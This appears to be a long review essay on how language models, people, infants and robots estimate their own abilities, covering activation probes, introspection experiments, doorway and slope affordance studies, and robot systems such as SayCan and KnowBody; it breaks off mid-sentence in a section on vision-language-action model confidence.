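Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded a model's activations at the end of each question, before it had written anything. They then let it answer and marked the result. If μ₁ is the average list of activations for questions it got right and μ₀ the average for those it got wrong, the probe uses the difference between them:

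w = μ₁ − μ₀

For a new question with activations h, the score is

score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 2) for right answers and (0, 2) for wrong ones. Then w is (4, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 2). A new question with activations (3, 5) scores (1 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 4 = 1. The score is positive, so the question resembles those the model got right.

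The researchers fitted the probe to trivia questions and tried it on other subjects. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with an outside predictor that had learned from the same outcomes but saw only the text of the question. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested:

| | Trivia | Countries of cities | Simple arithmetic | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
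| Probe | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.694 | 0.913 | 0.598 |
| Outside predictor | 0.759 | 0.672 | 0.449 | 0.573 |

The probe carried over well to questions about cities but was useless on the school problems, which take several steps. On trivia, the outside predictor beat the probe for the other five models. The probe's main advantage was on unfamiliar subjects, and 160 marked questions were enough for it to perform robustly. The probe's scores were usually among the lowest when models replied "I don't know", so the models' decisions to abstain seem related to what the probe measures.

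Results are more mixed for harder problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used contest mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Their probes predicted the human ratings well, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. On programming problems, a probe for one small model reached an AUROC of 0.91, but a method that used only the words in the problem reached 0.86, so the text alone contained much of the signal.

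The probes also worked less well when the model reasoned for longer. When GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting was raised from low to high, its success on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76, so some of the information remained in a form the simple probe could not detect. Longer reasoning probably also makes the outcome depend more on steps the model has not yet taken. A coding agent's job has many such steps, which would limit what anyone could learn from its activations at the start.

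Unlike these comparisons, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used another language model's activations as the observer. It trained probes to predict one model's correctness either from its own activations or from those of a different model reading the same question. Over whole sets of questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe on Qwen could therefore predict Llama's success fairly well just by predicting Qwen's. To remove this effect, the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better than another model's did for facts, typically by about 0.02 in AUROC, but gave no advantage in mathematics.

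Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage on factual questions comes from what each model remembers. This advantage is consistent with the small difference that Kadavath and colleagues found when they trained models to estimate the "probability that I know". Ashuach and colleagues did not test coding, but a code repair that takes many steps of reasoning may be more like mathematics than recalling a fact.

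### Information the model does not report

Llama's activations predicted its success at trivia much better than its stated confidence did. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) similarly found that probes picked the correct option more often than the models did. These results suggest but do not establish that models contain information about their abilities that their outputs don't reflect.

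In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues disturbed a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence that was. Early in pretraining, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The model later learned to report information that was already in its activations early on. However, a probe was right 37.2% of the time even on an untrained network with random weights. Such a network has no knowledge, so finding information with a probe is weak evidence that a model knows it.

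Rubin and colleagues also trained the probe on hundreds of trials labelled with the right answer, but gave the model no examples. A probe for success similarly needs attempts marked as successes or failures, because the activations alone don't show which pattern goes with success. Reading an agent's abilities from its activations therefore still means learning from its past results.

The information can be useful even if the model never reports it. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose which of several models should handle each mathematics problem, and matched the accuracy of the best model at up to 70% lower cost. But the knowledge of what each model can do is then in the program that assigns the problems. An agent has this knowledge itself only if the signal affects its own estimates or decisions, as may happen when a model says "I don't know".

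A probe may also detect the model's opinion of its answer rather than whether the answer is right. The two usually agree, so Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at cases where they conflict. Four models answered questions about mathematics and films, then judged their own answers. Standard probes often gave higher scores to wrong answers the model accepted than to right answers it rejected. This happened in all eight tests where a probe trained on one subject was applied to the other, even when Lu had trained it only on whether answers were correct. Such a probe would share much of the model's overconfidence. Lu tested probes on finished answers, so probes that use only the question may behave differently.

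### Noticing a change inside

Some researchers have tested whether models can notice their internal states at all. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations while it was doing something else. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and place in the network.

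Lindsey counts a model's report about itself as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and isn't inferred from the model's own output. When a model calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to, the report is accurate but not introspective.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may detect only that something is unusual. They added trials that used the prompt alone to push a model towards a concept, without directly altering its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too. Singh and colleagues contrast their objection with the one in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which argues that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept.

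An agent that detected injected concepts perfectly would still not learn from this how often its repairs work, because an injected concept is present in the model when someone asks about it, while an ability becomes apparent over many attempts. A vague sense that something is unusual might still be useful if it tended to come before failures. Singh and colleagues would not count this as introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states as such. They point out that a simple rule could report tampering whenever the activations passed some threshold. Such a rule would be good enough for estimating success if it worked.

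### A secretly replaced model

Suppose a coding agent has succeeded at 80% of its repairs. Its developer then replaces the model with a weaker copy that will succeed at 50%, and leaves everything else the same, including the agent's name, system prompt, tools and outcome record. A user asks how likely the agent is to repair the login service. Before attempting a repair, does the copy have any way to know that the answer is now 50%?

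Nothing the model can read would show how far its own success rate has fallen. The outcome record gives a success rate of 80%, and a copy of the model that relied on it would have an overconfidence of 0.3. An outside observer with the same documents would make the same mistake. Text from pretraining could still help the model judge which repairs are harder than others.

But the copy's internal states are different, and an experiment by Binder and colleagues suggests that this could matter. They took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training also changed how it answered other prompts, but they did not train it to predict its new behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had at least partly kept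 up with the change. However, these were again short answers, and Blandfort and Pawar found that when training changed how often models behaved in certain ways, the models' predictions of those rates lagged behind.

The copy might therefore notice that it no longer knows a fact, such as the name of a setting that the repair requires. But trying to recall the name is already a small part of the repair, and simulating a short answer is much the same as attempting it without outputting it. The copy can't simulate a whole repair this way, because the repair depends on files it hasn't opened and tests it hasn't run.

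Even if the copy had an internal signal of difficulty, it would need to know what success rate went with each level of the signal. It could have inherited that link from the stronger model, which might have had a much better chance of success at the same signal level.

Unless the developer measured its success rate and told it, the copy would have to find out by working. Suppose it considers a replacement as likely as not, and then five of its next ten repairs fail. Each failure is 2.5 times as likely for the weaker model as for the stronger one (0.5 / 0.2), and each success is 0.625 times as likely (0.5 / 0.8). Together the ten results multiply the odds of a replacement by

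2.5⁵ × 0.625⁵ ≈ 9.3

so the copy should now be about 90% sure that it is the weaker model.

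## How people learn the limits of their own bodies

People's abilities can change suddenly too. Someone who fits between two passengers on a crowded train may get stuck in the same gap after putting on a backpack. The psychologist James Gibson treated an affordance, such as the possibility of passing through a gap, as a relation between a body and its surroundings. Whether a 30 cm gap is passable depends on who is going through it and what they are carrying.

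*Development of affordance perception and recalibration in children and adults* (Franchak, 2019) contrasts two accounts of how people perceive affordances. On the computational account, someone deciding whether they can sit on a high seat perceives their leg length and the seat's height, then works out the answer from the two. On Gibson's account, they perceive the relation directly, for example the seat's height as a proportion of their own eye height. In an experiment that favours Gibson's account, people wearing platform shoes gradually learned which seats they could sit on, and their judgments did not depend on how tall they thought the shoes were.

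Experiments like this can isolate the effect of feedback because a researcher can change a person's body in seconds and leave everything else the same. Healthy young adults judge their own abilities quite well, according to *Training effects of affordance judgments in four different settings*, so a large error after the change is probably due to it. The researcher can then control whether the person can look, walk around or try the action, and see which corrects the error.

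### Squeezing through a doorway

Franchak and colleagues built a doorway with a sliding wall that they could set to the nearest half centimetre. Volunteers put on a backpack stuffed with stiff cardboard, stood a few metres away and said when the doorway was the narrowest they could squeeze through sideways. The researchers later found the narrowest doorway each volunteer could actually get through, and took the difference between the two widths as the error.

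*Effectiveness of adults' spontaneous exploration while perceiving affordances for squeezing through doorways* (Labinger, Monson and Franchak, 2018) summarises earlier results. Just after putting on a backpack, adults misjudged how narrow a doorway they could squeeze through by 6–8 cm. Twenty attempts at squeezing through doorways of various widths cut the error to 2–3 cm, and later work found that as few as five could be enough. Neither walking around the room in the backpack nor looking at the doorway repeatedly from a distance reduced the error. Seeing the backpack helped only a little, and people who wore it on their front still made large errors until they had practised.

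When people try to squeeze through a doorway while wearing a backpack, they find out whether they fit, and they may also feel the door press against the backpack. *Rate of recalibration to changing affordances for squeezing through doorways* set out to separate the effects of the result and the feeling, and its experiments supported the view that the result is what matters.

People needed to experience both successes and failures to learn their limits, probably because each kind of result bounds the limit from only one side. Someone who fits through a 30 cm opening learns that their limit is 30 cm or less, but it could be 29 or 22. If they then get stuck at 26 cm, the limit must lie between 26 and 30. They would have learned much less from any number of further successes at 30 cm or more.

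People misjudge their abilities less when their bodies change slowly. Franchak and Adolph (2013), in *Gut estimates*, tested pregnant women every month and found that their decisions about which doorways they could fit through stayed accurate as their bellies grew. When other adults put on a pack that imitated a pregnant belly, their first judgments were off by 10.5 cm on average, but the error fell to 2.4 cm after twenty attempts. Months of bumping into furniture and edging past people may have given the pregnant women similar practice.

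### When ordinary movement is enough

For some other actions, such as sitting down, practice gave no advantage. People in platform shoes did not have to try any seats to learn which ones they could sit on. The slight sway of their bodies as they stood was enough, because it shifted their view of a seat in a way that related its height to their eye height.

First-time wheelchair users misjudged which overhead barriers they could roll under. Their judgments improved after they wheeled themselves around the laboratory for a couple of minutes, and those who had practised going under barriers did no better than those who had only wheeled around.

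Squeezing through a doorway probably differs from passing under a barrier because bodies compress. A person's body can compress by 3–8 cm as they push through, depending on the door and how hard they push, and they can't see from across the room how much it will. When someone passes under a barrier without touching it, their body doesn't compress, so what they see as they move can be enough to judge whether they fit.

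These results support the conclusion that people need to practice an action to learn their limit only when no easier source of information reveals it. Labinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove practice is ever strictly necessary, because no one can test every other way of exploring. Perhaps people would learn their limit by hefting the backpack or spinning in circles.

Prior experience with a movement also affects how quickly people adapt. *Visuomotor Control of Human Adaptive Locomotion*, a review of how people steer through their surroundings, reports that people carrying a 63 cm bar were very successful at walking through doorways almost immediately. Yet young adults who had never used a wheelchair underestimated the space it needed. The review suggests that people adapt quickly only when they have already learned the underlying behaviour well, as they have with walking.

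### Adults who could choose when to practise

Labinger and colleagues let people choose how much to practise, whereas in most of these experiments the researchers decided. They showed 90 students wearing backpacks 30 doorways of different widths and asked whether they would fit through each one. Before answering, one group could explore in any way except trying to go through. A second group could also practise going through, and a third could practise and would earn $5 if their judgments afterwards were accurate to within 2.5 cm. At the end, everyone attempted 15 doorways, with the researchers making the next one narrower after each success and wider after each failure. The table gives the average error in centimetres.

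| | Before exploring | After exploring freely | After 15 required attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice forbidden | 8.7 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Practice allowed | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Practice allowed, accuracy rewarded | 8.0 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

The students who could not practise walked up to the doorway, touched it and turned sideways to compare themselves with it, but did not measurably improve. Those who could practise improved, but only about halfway. They tried to squeeze through on just 34% of trials. On 24% they walked up to the doorway without trying to fit through, and on 42% they stayed well back. Eight of the 60 never practised, although they knew they could.

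The students were good at choosing when to explore. They most often tried the doorways they were least confident about, which were near their limit or slightly wider, and almost never tried ones that were far too small. But their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had explored enough. On a scale from 1 to 7, the group that could not practise rated its confidence at 5.0 before exploring and 5.3 afterwards, though its error was more than 8 cm both times.

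Labinger and colleagues suggest that the students stopped halfway because they made the wrong kind of attempts. They tried doorways slightly wider than their limit on about 65% of trials and slightly narrower ones on about 25%, so they rarely failed. Some also put a shoulder into the doorway and pulled back without really pushing. Too little practice cannot fully explain the result, since the students averaged about ten attempts each, twice as many as had been enough in earlier work. Offering them money did not make them practise more, though $5 may have been too little.

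Franchak's 2019 experiment shows how caution can keep people from correcting a mistaken belief about their limits. Children and adults said whether they could fit through each doorway, and tried it only if they said yes. Someone who can fit through a 24 cm doorway but believes their limit is 30 cm would refuse anything narrower than 30 cm, fit through every doorway they try, and never find out that they are wrong. Some very cautious people in the experiment failed to adjust to the backpack because they never got stuck.

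At 17 months, toddlers wedged themselves into impossibly small doorways on trial after trial without becoming more accurate. Even at ages four to seven, children tried the informative doorways but had trouble learning from the results. Adults can learn from failure but avoid it, so neither children nor adults get the full benefit of practice.

### Crawlers and new walkers

Karen Adolph, a psychologist who studies how infants learn to move, followed babies from their first weeks of crawling until they could walk. Early on, they crawled headfirst down slopes far too steep for them. Over several weeks they learned to crawl down the safe slopes and to slide down or avoid the rest. When they began to walk, they went straight off the slopes they had just learned to avoid. At a 36° slope, the same baby would refuse to go down when starting on hands and knees, then fall when starting upright a moment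 later. Errors declined again over weeks of walking, but no faster than they had with crawling.

*Specificity of Learning* (Adolph, 2000) found the same split between sitting and crawling. Nineteen nine-month-olds, who had been sitting for an average of 104 days and crawling for 45, faced a gap 76 cm deep while an adult offered a toy on the other side. An experimenter caught them if they fell. At gaps beyond their ability, they fell on 19% of trials when sitting and 61% when crawling. Six infants tried to crawl over every gap, including one 90 cm wide, although they judged the gaps accurately when sitting.

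*The role of locomotion in psychological development* offers a rival explanation, that moving around gives infants a general wariness of heights. This wariness cannot explain the gap results by itself, because the height was the same in both postures. The babies also had not simply learned that the experimenter would catch them, since the experimenter was still there when they sat and refused.

The babies did not learn from falling, at least within a session. When a baby fell into a gap, Adolph presented the same gap on the next trial, and the baby tried again 88% of the time. In the slope study, babies who had not repeatedly practised on the laboratory's slopes judged them about as well as babies who had, if they were the same age and had been moving around for as long. This suggests that weeks of uneventful crawling over ordinary floors had taught them which slopes they could manage. Ordinary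 movement was enough for the infants, as it was for the wheelchair users, as long as it was in the posture they were using.

*Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues, 2008) separated experience from age by comparing 26 crawlers and 25 new walkers, all 12 months old. The crawlers had been crawling for three and a half months on average, and the walkers had been walking for only about five weeks. The researchers found the steepest slope each infant could manage, which averaged 20° for the crawlers and 12° for the walkers, and then set the test slopes relative to that limit. The table shows how often infants tried to crawl or walk down each slope.

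| | 10° shallower than limit | At the limit | 10° steeper than limit | 50° slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawlers | 75% | 33% | 15% | 2% |
| New walkers | 97% | 89% | 75% | 58% |

No infant succeeded on a slope 10° steeper than their limit, so the walkers misjudged their ability every time they tried one. The crawlers erred towards caution and often refused slopes they could have crawled down.

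### What carries over from crawling

Adolph argues that infants have to learn each posture separately, because balance works differently in each. A sitting baby sways around the hips, a crawling one around the wrists and a walking one around the ankles. Within a posture, infants adjust well even as they grow and get stronger.

Some evidence suggests that part of what infants learn about drops by crawling carries over to walking. In *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour*, Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020) tested 58 crawlers and 44 walkers, each in a slack safety harness, once at a 75 cm drop and once at the edge of a tub of water. At the dry drop, walkers who fell and walkers who did not had the same average walking experience, 1.86 months. If walkers had to learn about drops all over again, those who avoided falling should have been walking for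 longer. However, infants who had crawled for longer before they walked were more likely to avoid falling at the dry drop. Burnay and colleagues conclude that infants learn about drops by crawling and then only have to adjust that knowledge to walking.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Among walkers of the same age, each extra month of crawling multiplied the estimated odds of avoiding the dry drop by 1.46, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 2.42, which includes no effect. At the water, crawling experience alone did not predict who fell. The researchers also counted every fall, including those of infants who lost their balance while exploring the edge. Seven of the 16 walkers who fell at the dry drop were sitting, squatting or on all fours at the time, so their falls are weak evidence of whether they could judge a drop for walking.

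In the slope experiment, walkers with more walking experience tried the risky slopes less often. An earlier study found that new walkers avoided a drop more consistently than crawlers of the same age, but it used a "visual cliff", an apparent drop covered with safety glass. Babies could lean on the glass or test it with a foot, and doing so at a real edge would have made them fall. Together, the studies are good evidence that crawling does not fully prepare infants for walking, but they leave open whether it gives them a head start.

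### When a warning can replace experience

A parent can warn a baby that it can't walk off a table. The best-known test of whether babies use such advice involved a visual cliff, a drop covered with glass, that was 30 cm deep. Mothers stood on the far side and made either a happy or a fearful face. Of the 12-month-old crawlers, 74% crossed when the mother looked happy and none when she looked afraid. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) points out that 11 of the 17 babies who saw the fearful face moved onto the glass before turning back, so they would have fallen without it.

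Results from real slopes and drops were less reassuring. In the slope experiment, mothers encouraged their infants on some trials and warned them on others, using any words, gestures and expressions they liked. Warnings made new walkers less likely to step onto the 50° slope, but they still stepped onto it on 48% of trials. Karasik and colleagues repeated the test with 30 infants at an adjustable drop. New walkers stepped off a 90 cm cliff on 30% of trials when their mothers warned them and 45% when their mothers encouraged them. At drops only 6 cm beyond their limit, warnings did not help: new walkers stepped off on 64% of trials with a warning and 55% with encouragement. There were only ten new walkers, so these percentages are rough.

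More experienced infants used advice selectively. Eighteen-month-olds who had walked for about five months followed their mothers' advice only at drops near the limit of their ability. They stepped down the smallest drop whatever their mothers said, and refused to walk off dangerous ones even when their mothers called them. When researchers put infants of this age in slippery Teflon-soled shoes, they began to follow advice on shallow slopes they would normally find easy. They seem to have recognised that they no longer knew what they could do. New walkers apparently don't recognise when they don't know their own limits, so they don't know when they need advice. They did notice the advice, since infants in every group hesitated almost twice as long after a warning.

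An infant therefore needs some experience before a warning is of much use. In a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, Adolph concludes that safety measures for infants should pay special attention to newly emerging skills.

In these experiments, however, the advice carried no information about which slopes or drops were dangerous, because the researchers told the mothers to ignore steepness and height. Most of it was also general, such as "Come on" or "No, stop", and in the drop-off study no mother suggested a safer way down, such as going backwards. Infants were therefore sensible to ignore it when they could see for themselves whether a slope or drop was safe.

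Adults can learn from more specific verbal feedback. In one of the doorway experiments, some people wearing backpacks only judged whether they would fit, and an experimenter told them after each judgment whether it was right. They corrected their errors, as did people who practised. But the experimenter knew the right answers only because each person had first squeezed through doorways without being able to see them, which revealed their real limit.

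## How robots learn which actions will work

A robot can learn its limits by trying actions and finding out whether they work. With enough recorded attempts, a program can learn to predict the result for objects the robot has never touched. The predictions apply only to robots with a similar body.

### Labels from a robot's own attempts

In *Learning Affordances from Interactive Exploration using an Object-level Map* (2025), Wulkop, Özdemir and colleagues had a simulated robot explore furnished living rooms and try to pick up or push what it found. The simulator reported whether each attempt succeeded. The program stored the results in a three-dimensional map that kept track of each object separately, even after the robot moved it. If the robot lifted a book, the program could label that book as liftable in every camera image that showed it, so one attempt produced many training examples.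 After each round of exploration, the researchers trained a neural network on these images to predict which parts of a scene the robot could pick up or push.

To test the network, the researchers placed the robot in front of each of 236 objects in five unfamiliar rooms and tried both actions. When the network predicted that the robot could pick an object up, it was right 85% of the time. But it recognised only 47% of the objects the robot could in fact pick up. An earlier method that kept no map recognised 12%. The map did not help with pushing, where the full system judged 61% of objects correctly, while a simpler version without the map or object outlines judged 76% correctly.

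The network may have missed so many objects partly because of how the robot explored. The robot lost a point for every failed action, and the program removed objects with a low predicted chance of success from the robot's choices. If the network wrongly ruled out an object early on, the robot might never try it and discover the mistake. Some very cautious people in Franchak's doorway experiment failed to adjust to their backpacks for the same reason. Wulkop and colleagues did not test whether this happened to their robot.

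Later in training, the program also labelled objects the robot had never touched, using the network's own predictions when they were above 0.9 or below 0.1. This seems to have made later attempts more successful, but any confident but wrong prediction would become part of the network's training data.

### SayCan and the probability of success

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early system that combined a language model's general knowledge with a robot's experience. The robot was a single arm on a wheeled base, with a list of short skills such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the apple". In a real kitchen, there was no simulator to determine whether an attempt had succeeded, so three people watched a video of each one and it counted as a success if at least two of them agreed that it was.

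For each skill, SayCan combines two estimates. A language model scores how likely the skill is to be the right next step, given the instruction and the steps so far. A value function uses the camera image to estimate how likely the skill is to succeed now.

In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts the total reward an agent will receive from its current state onwards. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. The total reward is then 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected value is

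V(state) = P(success) × 1 + P(failure) × 0 = P(success)

A skill's value depends on the reward as well as its chance of success. If a success earned one point and a failure lost one, the value would be P(success) − P(failure), which is negative for any skill that fails more often than it succeeds. Many systems also discount later rewards. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each step, a skill that always succeeds after 50 steps has a value of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

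The value function learns by moving its estimate at each moment towards its estimate at the next one, and its final estimate towards the actual result. Over many attempts, successes and failures affect earlier and earlier estimates, back to the start of the skill.

SayCan assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a successful one makes progress only if it was the right step. The chance that a skill makes progress is therefore proportional to

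P(right next step | instruction) × P(success | current state)

Here is an invented example. Someone tells the robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?", and there is no sponge in view.

| Skill | Right next step | Success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up a sponge that isn't there, while SayCan chooses to find one first. When the sponge comes into view, the chance of success might rise to 0.80, and the robot would probably try to pick it up next.

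SayCan always picks the skill with the highest product, with no threshold below which the robot would decline a request. If every success estimate were twice as high as it should be, the robot would make the same choices, so the estimates need to rank the skills correctly but don't have to be calibrated. The list of skills does keep the robot from proposing actions it can't perform, such as vacuuming up the spill, which a language model without the list might suggest.

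Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions and asked people whether each plan was correct. They compared the system with two versions that had no value function. In one, the robot used the skill that the language model scored highest. In the other, the model wrote a plan freely, and a program matched each step to the most similar skill. Eleven of the instructions tested whether the plan suited the robot's current situation, such as "Put the coke on the counter" when the robot might already be holding the can.

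| | Correct plans, all instructions | Correct plans, the 11 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 84% | 64% |
| Language model's highest-scoring skill | 67% | 18% |
| Language model's free plan | 74% | 36% |

The language model got most plans right using only its training text and the examples in its prompt. The value functions helped most when the right step depended on the situation. However, they used the robot's camera, while the language model had no visual input. Part of the gain must therefore come from detecting where the can was, rather than from estimating how reliably the arm could lift it. A language model given the camera images might have closed some of the gap without any record of the robot's attempts.

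Skills trained by imitating demonstrations worked better than those trained by reinforcement learning, but the value functions came from reinforcement learning. For a skill learned by imitation, the estimate therefore described a different controller from the one moving the arm, which is another reason to be careful about calling this self-knowledge.

The robot running SayCan could fail even when its plan was correct. It completed 74% of the instructions in the practice kitchen where it had learned its skills, and 60% in a real one. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

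### Learning from videos and appearance

Collecting attempts is slow, and failures can break things, so researchers have looked for what a robot can learn beforehand. Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues (2023), in *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics*, used videos of people handling everyday objects. Their software finds the first frame in which a hand touches something, marks the points of contact and tracks the hand's movement afterwards. It then maps the contact points and the hand's path onto an earlier frame without the person in it. From many such frames, a network learns to predict from an image of a closed door where someone would grip it and which way they would pull.

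The robot must already be able to move its gripper to a chosen point, and its camera must be calibrated so that a point in the image corresponds to a position in space. The robot also had to make its own attempts, guided by the network, with between 30 and 150 for each of eight tasks, such as opening a cabinet or lifting a lid. The researchers then gave it a picture of the goal. In one test, it repeated the attempts that had come closest to the picture, and in another, it used a controller trained on the collected attempts.

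Averaged over both tests, the robot succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 25% for the next best method that learned from videos. When it chose where to take hold and how to move at random, it succeeded about 14% of the time, so the videos gave it a large head start. But its success rate was at least 90% for doors and drawers and at most 30% for a task with a knife. It had to try the tasks to find that out, because a video of what a human hand can do shows little about how often a particular gripper will manage the same thing.

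A robot's appearance gives even weaker evidence. Khadke and Veloso (2017), in *Inferring Capabilities by Experimentation*, give the example of two floor-cleaning robots that look similar. The Roomba can clean carpets but not wet floors, and the Braava can clean wet floors but not carpets. They suggest using a robot's appearance to list tasks it might be able to do, and then experimenting to find out when it can do them. They built only the experimentation part and left listing tasks from appearance to future work.

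In one system, a separate program experiments on the robot. It chooses each experiment to reduce the expected error in its model as much as possible. In tests with NAO, a small humanoid robot that had to kick a ball in a given direction, this method produced an accurate model sooner than random experiments did. When the researchers programmed NAO to detect balls of only one size, the program identified ball size as missing from its model.

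They also used the program to learn which objects another robot, Pepper, could pick up. It tested 12 kinds of object, which differed in shape, size and weight, in two trials of 70 experiments. It then scored each kind by comparing Pepper with an ideal robot that never fails. If Pepper succeeds with probability p whichever arm it uses, the score is

score = 1 / (1 + ln(1/p))

Perfect reliability scores 1, a 50% chance of success scores 0.59 and a 10% chance scores 0.30. To test whether the scores were useful, the researchers had a person clear a table with Pepper and leave the last four objects for the robot. Pepper cleared 1.8 of them on average when the person left objects at random, and 3.4 when the person left only kinds with high scores. There were only five rounds of each, but the difference is large. As in the work by Verma and colleagues, the knowledge was in the program rather than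 in the robot.

### Frozen models that keep notes on their attempts

In the systems above, the robot's attempts changed a network or a statistical model. A frozen general-purpose model, whose internal connections stay the same, can also learn from attempts by reading notes on what happened.

Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, had GPT-5-mini direct a robot arm. GPT-5-mini wrote a plan as a list of short instructions. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a short instruction into movements, controlled the arm as it carried them out. GPT-5-mini then compared images from before and after each step and judged whether the step had succeeded. If it hadn't, GPT-5-mini described what had happened instead and suggested a cause and a small change that might help. All these notes went into its prompt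 for the next attempt.

In one attempt, GPT-5-mini told the arm to put a green cube on a purple plate, but the arm put a can of green beans there instead. GPT-5-mini used this in its next plan by asking for the can. In another attempt, the notes listed a sponge as too wide for the gripper, and later plans took this into account.

The arm had up to five attempts at each of three tasks, such as stacking three objects, and its success rate rose with more attempts. Without feedback, the planner almost never succeeded. It also did much worse when its notes included only successful steps, because it could find a workable plan only by luck. People squeezing through doorways likewise needed to experience failures as well as successes. On a task that involved emptying bowls, the notes were more useful when they described and explained the failures as well as recording whether each step had succeeded.

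The planner's explanations were sometimes wrong. If the arm placed a block badly, GPT-5-mini might attribute the failure to the wording of the instruction and give a more precise version of the same instruction. If a difficult step happened to work early on, the planner tended to keep using it even after repeated failures. A planner that counted successes and failures would make this mistake less often. The objects also started in the same places on each attempt within a trial, so the planner may have partly learned the solution to one particular arrangement.

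KnowBody, a harness from September 2026, gives a frozen model more precise knowledge of its body. Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Body*, point out that a model may know very well how to write a digit without knowing where the tip of the robot's pen is. The robot takes commands for the position of its hand, but the writing happens at the tip. KnowBody therefore keeps a body model that the planner can consult. It covers three things:

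- how the view from the camera on the wrist shifts when the arm moves in a given direction
- where a fingertip or the tip of a held tool is in relation to the point that the commands control
- whether the arm can follow a continuous path to a target, as well as reach the target itself

To put a tip in the right place, KnowBody subtracts its offset from the target position:

hand position = target position − R × offset

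The offset is measured relative to the hand, and R accounts for the hand's orientation. Suppose the pen tip is 12 cm below the control point when the hand points straight down. To write on a table, the robot must move the control point to 12 cm above the surface. If the planner sent the control point to the surface itself, the arm would drive the pen into the table.

The first body model comes from a single recording of the robot putting bread in a basket, together with the robot's specifications and separate measurements. The recording includes movements in only some directions. If the planner queries a relation that the evidence doesn't cover, the body model returns "unknown", which is not a prediction of failure. The harness also records a result as unknown, rather than as no effect, if something blocked the camera's view. The planner can then look from another angle or make a small test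 movement. KnowBody doesn't estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed.

In the main experiment, the researchers compared KnowBody with OpenAI's ordinary Codex harness. Both used the same frozen model, which the paper identifies only as GPT6, and each tried all four tasks four times. In a second experiment, KnowBody could update its knowledge between attempts, and the robot repeated each task until it had succeeded five times. A planning round is one decision by the model.

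| | Codex harness | KnowBody | Planning rounds, first to fifth success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy duck in a box | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 17 to 10 |
| Push an apple onto paper | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 19 to 9 |
| Write a digit | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 45 to 32 |
| Pour water into a bottle | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 71 to 48 |
| All trials | 25% | 75% | |

If the two harnesses were equally good, a gap as large as 75% against 25% over 32 trials would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The gap can't all be credited to the body model, though, because KnowBody also has other features, such as a separate check on whether the task is finished. Since the researchers had switched off updates between these trials, the gap reflects what the robot had at the start.

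Only the second experiment tests learning from attempts. The fifth success took 29% to 53% fewer planning rounds than the first. The robot also learned from the failures in between, but these counts exclude them, so it may have failed just as often as before. Each task had only one series of five successes, so some of the drop could be luck.

KnowBody can also correct its memories when its knowledge of its body changes. In another invented example, suppose its notes suggest that an apple doesn't move when the fingertip stops 5 mm short of it. New measurements then show that the finger is 5 mm longer than the robot assumed. The finger was touching the apple in those attempts, so the distance in the notes was wrong. KnowBody recalculates the distance from the original observations and stops using the rule until further evidence supports it. A plain list of successes and failures would have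 kept the mistake.

### Confidence in vision-language-action models

The planners in these two studies did not state a probability of success. Some vision-language-action models produce numbers that might serve as one. OpenVLA, for example, divides each movement into seven parts, such as opening or closing the gripper. For each part it assigns probabilities to a set of possible values and carries out the most probable one. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the seven highest probabilities and tested whether the result predicted success:

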